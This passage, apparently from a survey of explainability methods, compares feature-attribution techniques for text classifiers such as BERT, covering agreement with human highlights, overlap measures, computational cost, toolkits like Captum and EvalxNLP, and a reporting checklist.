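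Low agreement is much harder to interpret, because the model may not rely on the same words as people do. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions. The model still chose the same answer in 64% of cases. A faithful explanation of many of those answers would give the question little weight, but a person would mark it as essential, so a less faithful method could agree more with people.

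*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses human highlights to compare how plausible explanations are for posts about different demographic groups, but does not treat this comparison as a test of faithfulness.

Annotators also disagree, so researchers must decide what counts as a human highlight. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) includes every word that at least one annotator marked. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) also uses graded highlights, which give more weight to words that more annotators marked.

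Measures of overlap vary too. If people marked *superbly* and *acted*, and a method picks *superbly* and *dull*, the intersection over union (IoU) is 1/3 and the F1 score is 1/2. *Disagreeing Rationales* converts IoU into an F1 score with the formula 2 · IoU/(1 + IoU). For a single text, this always equals the ordinary token F1, so reporting both adds no information. Other software counts a match only if the IoU exceeds 50%, so it would find no match in this example.

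### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on Movie Reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. DeepLift did best on faithfulness, SHAP on agreement with people and IG on simplicity. DeepLift's lead was largest on the soft measures, which may overstate its faithfulness because they can favour a method merely for giving many words high scores.

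Simplicity depends only on the heat map. One measure is the entropy of the scores, which is lowest when a single token has all the weight. A method that always highlighted only the first token would therefore get a perfect result.

*A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025) compared LIME, SHAP, IG, layer-wise relevance propagation and an attention method on IMDB and tweets. Three machine-learning experts marked 100 texts from each dataset. IG agreed with the experts more on larger models, but less than LIME and SHAP did. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, by contrast, gradient methods were the most faithful, and their faithfulness held up better across languages. Their word rankings were also more similar to one another than to LIME's.

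In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (April 2026), Kancharla preferred IG to KernelSHAP and attention rollout for DistilBERT on SST-2. Kancharla compared the methods by looking at heat maps and reported no faithfulness scores. IG highlighted words such as *wonderful*, while rollout often highlighted punctuation and [CLS]. Kancharla defined faithfulness as highlighting words that "plausibly influence" the prediction, which is closer to plausibility. Kancharla also praised IG's stability over repeated runs, but IG uses no random sampling, so its scores for the same text can't vary.

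The table puts these results beside others from earlier sections:

| Study | Model | Test | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | BERT | Average of five properties | LIME on e-SNLI, gradient on reviews, gradient × input on tweets (both with L2 norm) |
| Zhou and Shah | RoBERTa | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Beam search, then LIME |
| Ju and colleagues | BERT | Drop in probability | Depends on the replacement |
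| Simons | BERT fact-checker | Match with the model's own selection | IG, which had access to the selection |
| Dhaini and colleagues | XLM-RoBERTa | Soft and other erasure measures | DeepLift |
| *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* | Several language models | Agreement with three experts | LIME and SHAP ahead of IG |
| Han and colleagues | BERT and others | Deletion | Contrast-CAT, which uses a deletion test to filter its maps |
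| Kancharla | DistilBERT | Inspection by eye | IG |
| Bastings and colleagues | BERT | Planted words | L1 and L2 norms of the gradient |
| Madsen, Reddy and Chandar | RoBERTa trained on masked text | Masking | Beam search and signed occlusion |
| Edin and colleagues | BERT and RoBERTa | Normalized AOPC on long Yelp reviews | DecompX |

The methods that do badly are more consistent across comparisons than the ones that do well. For BERT, the signed version of gradient × input was close to random in the comparison by Atanasova and colleagues and poor at finding planted words, which fits the way layer normalisation cancels its scores. LIME is often near the top, but only when it uses enough altered copies of the input. The L2 norm of the gradient is good at finding a decisive word and takes very little compute, but it can't show which class that word supports.

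### What each method costs

A forward pass runs the classifier once, and a backward pass computes gradients. Attribution doesn't need the gradients for the model's weights, which are used only in training. If the software skips them, a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass. The last column of the table is for software that skips them. The text has 128 tokens, of which 126 can be removed.

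| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient or gradient × input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepLift | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| IG, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Occlusion | 127 | 0 | 127 |
| Sequential IG, 10 steps per token | 1,260 | 1,260 | 2,520 |
| LIME, default settings | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | 12,502 | 0 | 12,502 |
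| Beam search for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, one beam | about 16,000 | 0 | about 16,000 |

If a forward pass takes 2 milliseconds, explaining 10,000 such texts would take 40 seconds with the gradient, 33 minutes with IG, 42 minutes with occlusion and 28 hours with LIME. Real times also depend on how many texts fit into memory at once, and backward passes need more memory because the software must keep the intermediate results of every layer.

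The measurements by Atanasova and colleagues fit this way of counting. For BERT on tweets of about 20 tokens, occlusion needed 12 times as much computation as the gradient. On the long film reviews, occlusion needed about 120 times as much and Shapley values about 4,500 times. LIME needed 570 times as much as the gradient on tweets but only 4 times as much on e-SNLI, although the texts are similar in length. At least one of these figures is probably wrong, or the settings differed.

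Heavy computation also limits how much testing researchers can do. Tropeano and colleagues averaged LIME and KernelSHAP over three seeds, and tested only 200 texts per dataset to save computation. Measuring comprehensiveness at five levels adds little to this, since it needs only five more runs.

Beam search is more competitive on short texts. On SST sentences, which average 19 words, Zhou and Shah's version with one beam took 0.38 seconds against LIME's 4.75 and scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.717 against 0.682). But the method optimises the same measures they used to evaluate it.

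### Toolkits

Dhaini and colleagues compare their own software, EvalxNLP, with existing libraries. Three of them cover most of what a developer of a text classifier would need:

- **Captum** offers 22 attribution methods and two measures, infidelity and sensitivity, but no ready-made way to rank the methods.
- **ferret** has five attribution methods and six measures, works directly with Hugging Face models, and includes datasets with human highlights.
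- **EvalxNLP** has eight attribution methods. It measures faithfulness with soft comprehensiveness, soft sufficiency and two deletion curves, one of which comes from Atanasova and colleagues. It also measures agreement with people and simplicity. A language model can turn the scores into sentences for non-experts.

Infidelity compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that occurs:

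INFD = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where φ is the vector of scores and I is a random change to the input. Sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly. Both depend on which changes the user allows, and small numerical changes to an embedding don't correspond to edits of a text.

Toolkits make comparisons easier to repeat, but their default settings can determine the result, as Captum's use of absolute values may have done. Users should check these settings before interpreting a ranking.

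### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attributions. Their examples concern a credit model and an image classifier. For IG on the film-review classifier, a report might look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | BERT-base, fine-tuned on SST-2; positive logit minus negative logit |
| 2. Units and display | Token scores added up to words; signed |
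| 3. Baseline | [MASK] for every token except [CLS] and [SEP] |
| 4. Meaning of a missing word | Its embedding moves to that of [MASK] |
| 5. Path or sampling | Straight line, 50 steps |
| 6. Mathematical guarantees | Completeness, apart from integration error |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | Sum within 2% of the output difference; no random draws |
| 8. Sanity check | Correlation of 0.05 with scores from a randomised model |
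| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Comprehensiveness of 0.35; rank correlation of 0.7 after one synonym swap |
| 10. Known weaknesses | The path passes through embeddings of no real word |

With these details, another researcher could repeat the calculation and notice when two studies use the same name for different methods. The checklist omits the score of a random attribution and the number of texts tested. Both belong beside item 9, because a comprehensiveness of 0.35 is hard to judge without them.

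Sarpong and Commey also suggest an order for investigating a disagreement between two methods. The first step is to check that both explain the same output and score the same units. The second is to compare how they treat missing words and which baselines they use. The third is to rerun each with more steps or samples to estimate its error. The methods disagree in substance only if the settings match and the errors are small. Simons's comparison would fail the first check because IG explained only the second of the model's two networks.
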